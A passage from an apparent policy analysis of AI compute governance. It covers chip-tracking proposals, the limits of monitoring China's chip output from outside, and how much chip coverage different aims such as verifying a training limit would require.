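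Allied governments might also offer access to advanced chips in return for cooperation. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries could import the best AI chips only if an international agency certified their AI regulation. The agreement would begin with a registry that gave each chip a unique number, then add random audits and, later, features built into the chips.

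Access to chips is a good incentive for Malaysia or Brazil but a weaker one for China, which has turned away most of the H200s on offer. HBM might work better, because Beijing asked for it in trade talks. But every stack supplied in exchange for inspections would help Huawei make more chips, so the inspections would have to work from the first shipment. If China later expelled the inspectors, it would keep the chips it had already made.

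### Living with partial coverage

Without an agreement, allied governments will have to monitor Chinese chip production from outside. Epoch AI's estimates from public information show that they can track total output fairly well. But the top of Epoch's range for Huawei's 2026 output is about 500,000 H100-equivalents above its central estimate, enough for five training clusters of 100,000 each.

An estimate this rough is good enough to see whether China is catching up. It can't show that nobody has hidden a cluster.

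Governments could also look for large data centres in satellite images, but Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips, because developers may learn to train one model across many smaller sites. They would prefer to follow chips out of the factory, but outsiders can't easily do that at SMIC, so intelligence agencies would have to rely on shipping records, purchases of power equipment and human sources. Barnett adds that internet providers might spot the traffic between sites training a model together, although a skilled operator could disguise it.

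Barnett argues that governments can track new chips today because a few plants make nearly all of them, and that tracking would become much harder if production spread. He rates losing track of new production as "difficult" to reverse, a step below releasing a dangerous model, which he rates "almost impossible" to reverse. Losing track of new chips would also make other problems worse. For example, better methods for training across many sites matter more when there are more untracked chips to use.

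Barnett therefore wants governments to keep chips and chipmaking as concentrated as they are now. He recommends controlling exports of chipmaking tools, or at least limiting them to places likely to accept inspections later. He also recommends selling fewer chips to small buyers and encouraging those buyers to rent from large cloud companies, which keeps the chips in fewer places. Since nobody knows how much spread would be too much, he advises acting early.

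He doesn't estimate how many factories would be too many, and China's supply chain is still fairly concentrated. One agreement could probably cover SMIC, Huawei's own plants, CXMT and XMC if Beijing wanted it. A second concentrated supply chain is mainly a political problem. Tracking would become much harder if China sold its tools and methods to other countries, or if dozens of Chinese companies built their own advanced plants.

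Export controls limit the number of advanced factories now, but they also give Chinese toolmakers the customers and experience they would need to equip factories elsewhere. Barnett treats the first effect as more important. That seems right while China can't make advanced lithography machines, but less certain once it can.

Partial coverage is least useful for enforcing a limit on training. At the 30% utilisation assumed earlier, about 43,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, and about 11,000 could do so in a year. Inspectors would have to account for 99.8% of the computing power that Nvidia and Huawei are expected to produce in 2026 to rule out the 90-day run, and more than 99.9% to rule out the year-long one. They would also have to find the chips from earlier years.

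Nobody can get there by regulating bound suppliers alone, since Huawei's share of the total is about 4%. Other aims ask for much less.

| Aim | Coverage it needs | Response that fits | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop smuggling of allied chips | Most bound chips must carry a location check; Huawei's chips don't matter | Location checks that buyers can inspect, and rental through large cloud companies | Millions of older chips without the check |
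| Keep a lead over China | No fixed share; Chinese output has to grow more slowly than the leaders need | Deny lithography tools, servicing and HBM, and limit sales of the best chips | Smuggled memory, or Chinese lithography machines |
| Verify a limit of 10^26 operations on training | At least 99.8% of chips, including Chinese ones | An agreement with China, with inspectors at factories and data centres | Hidden chips, training across many sites, or more efficient methods that make the limit too high |
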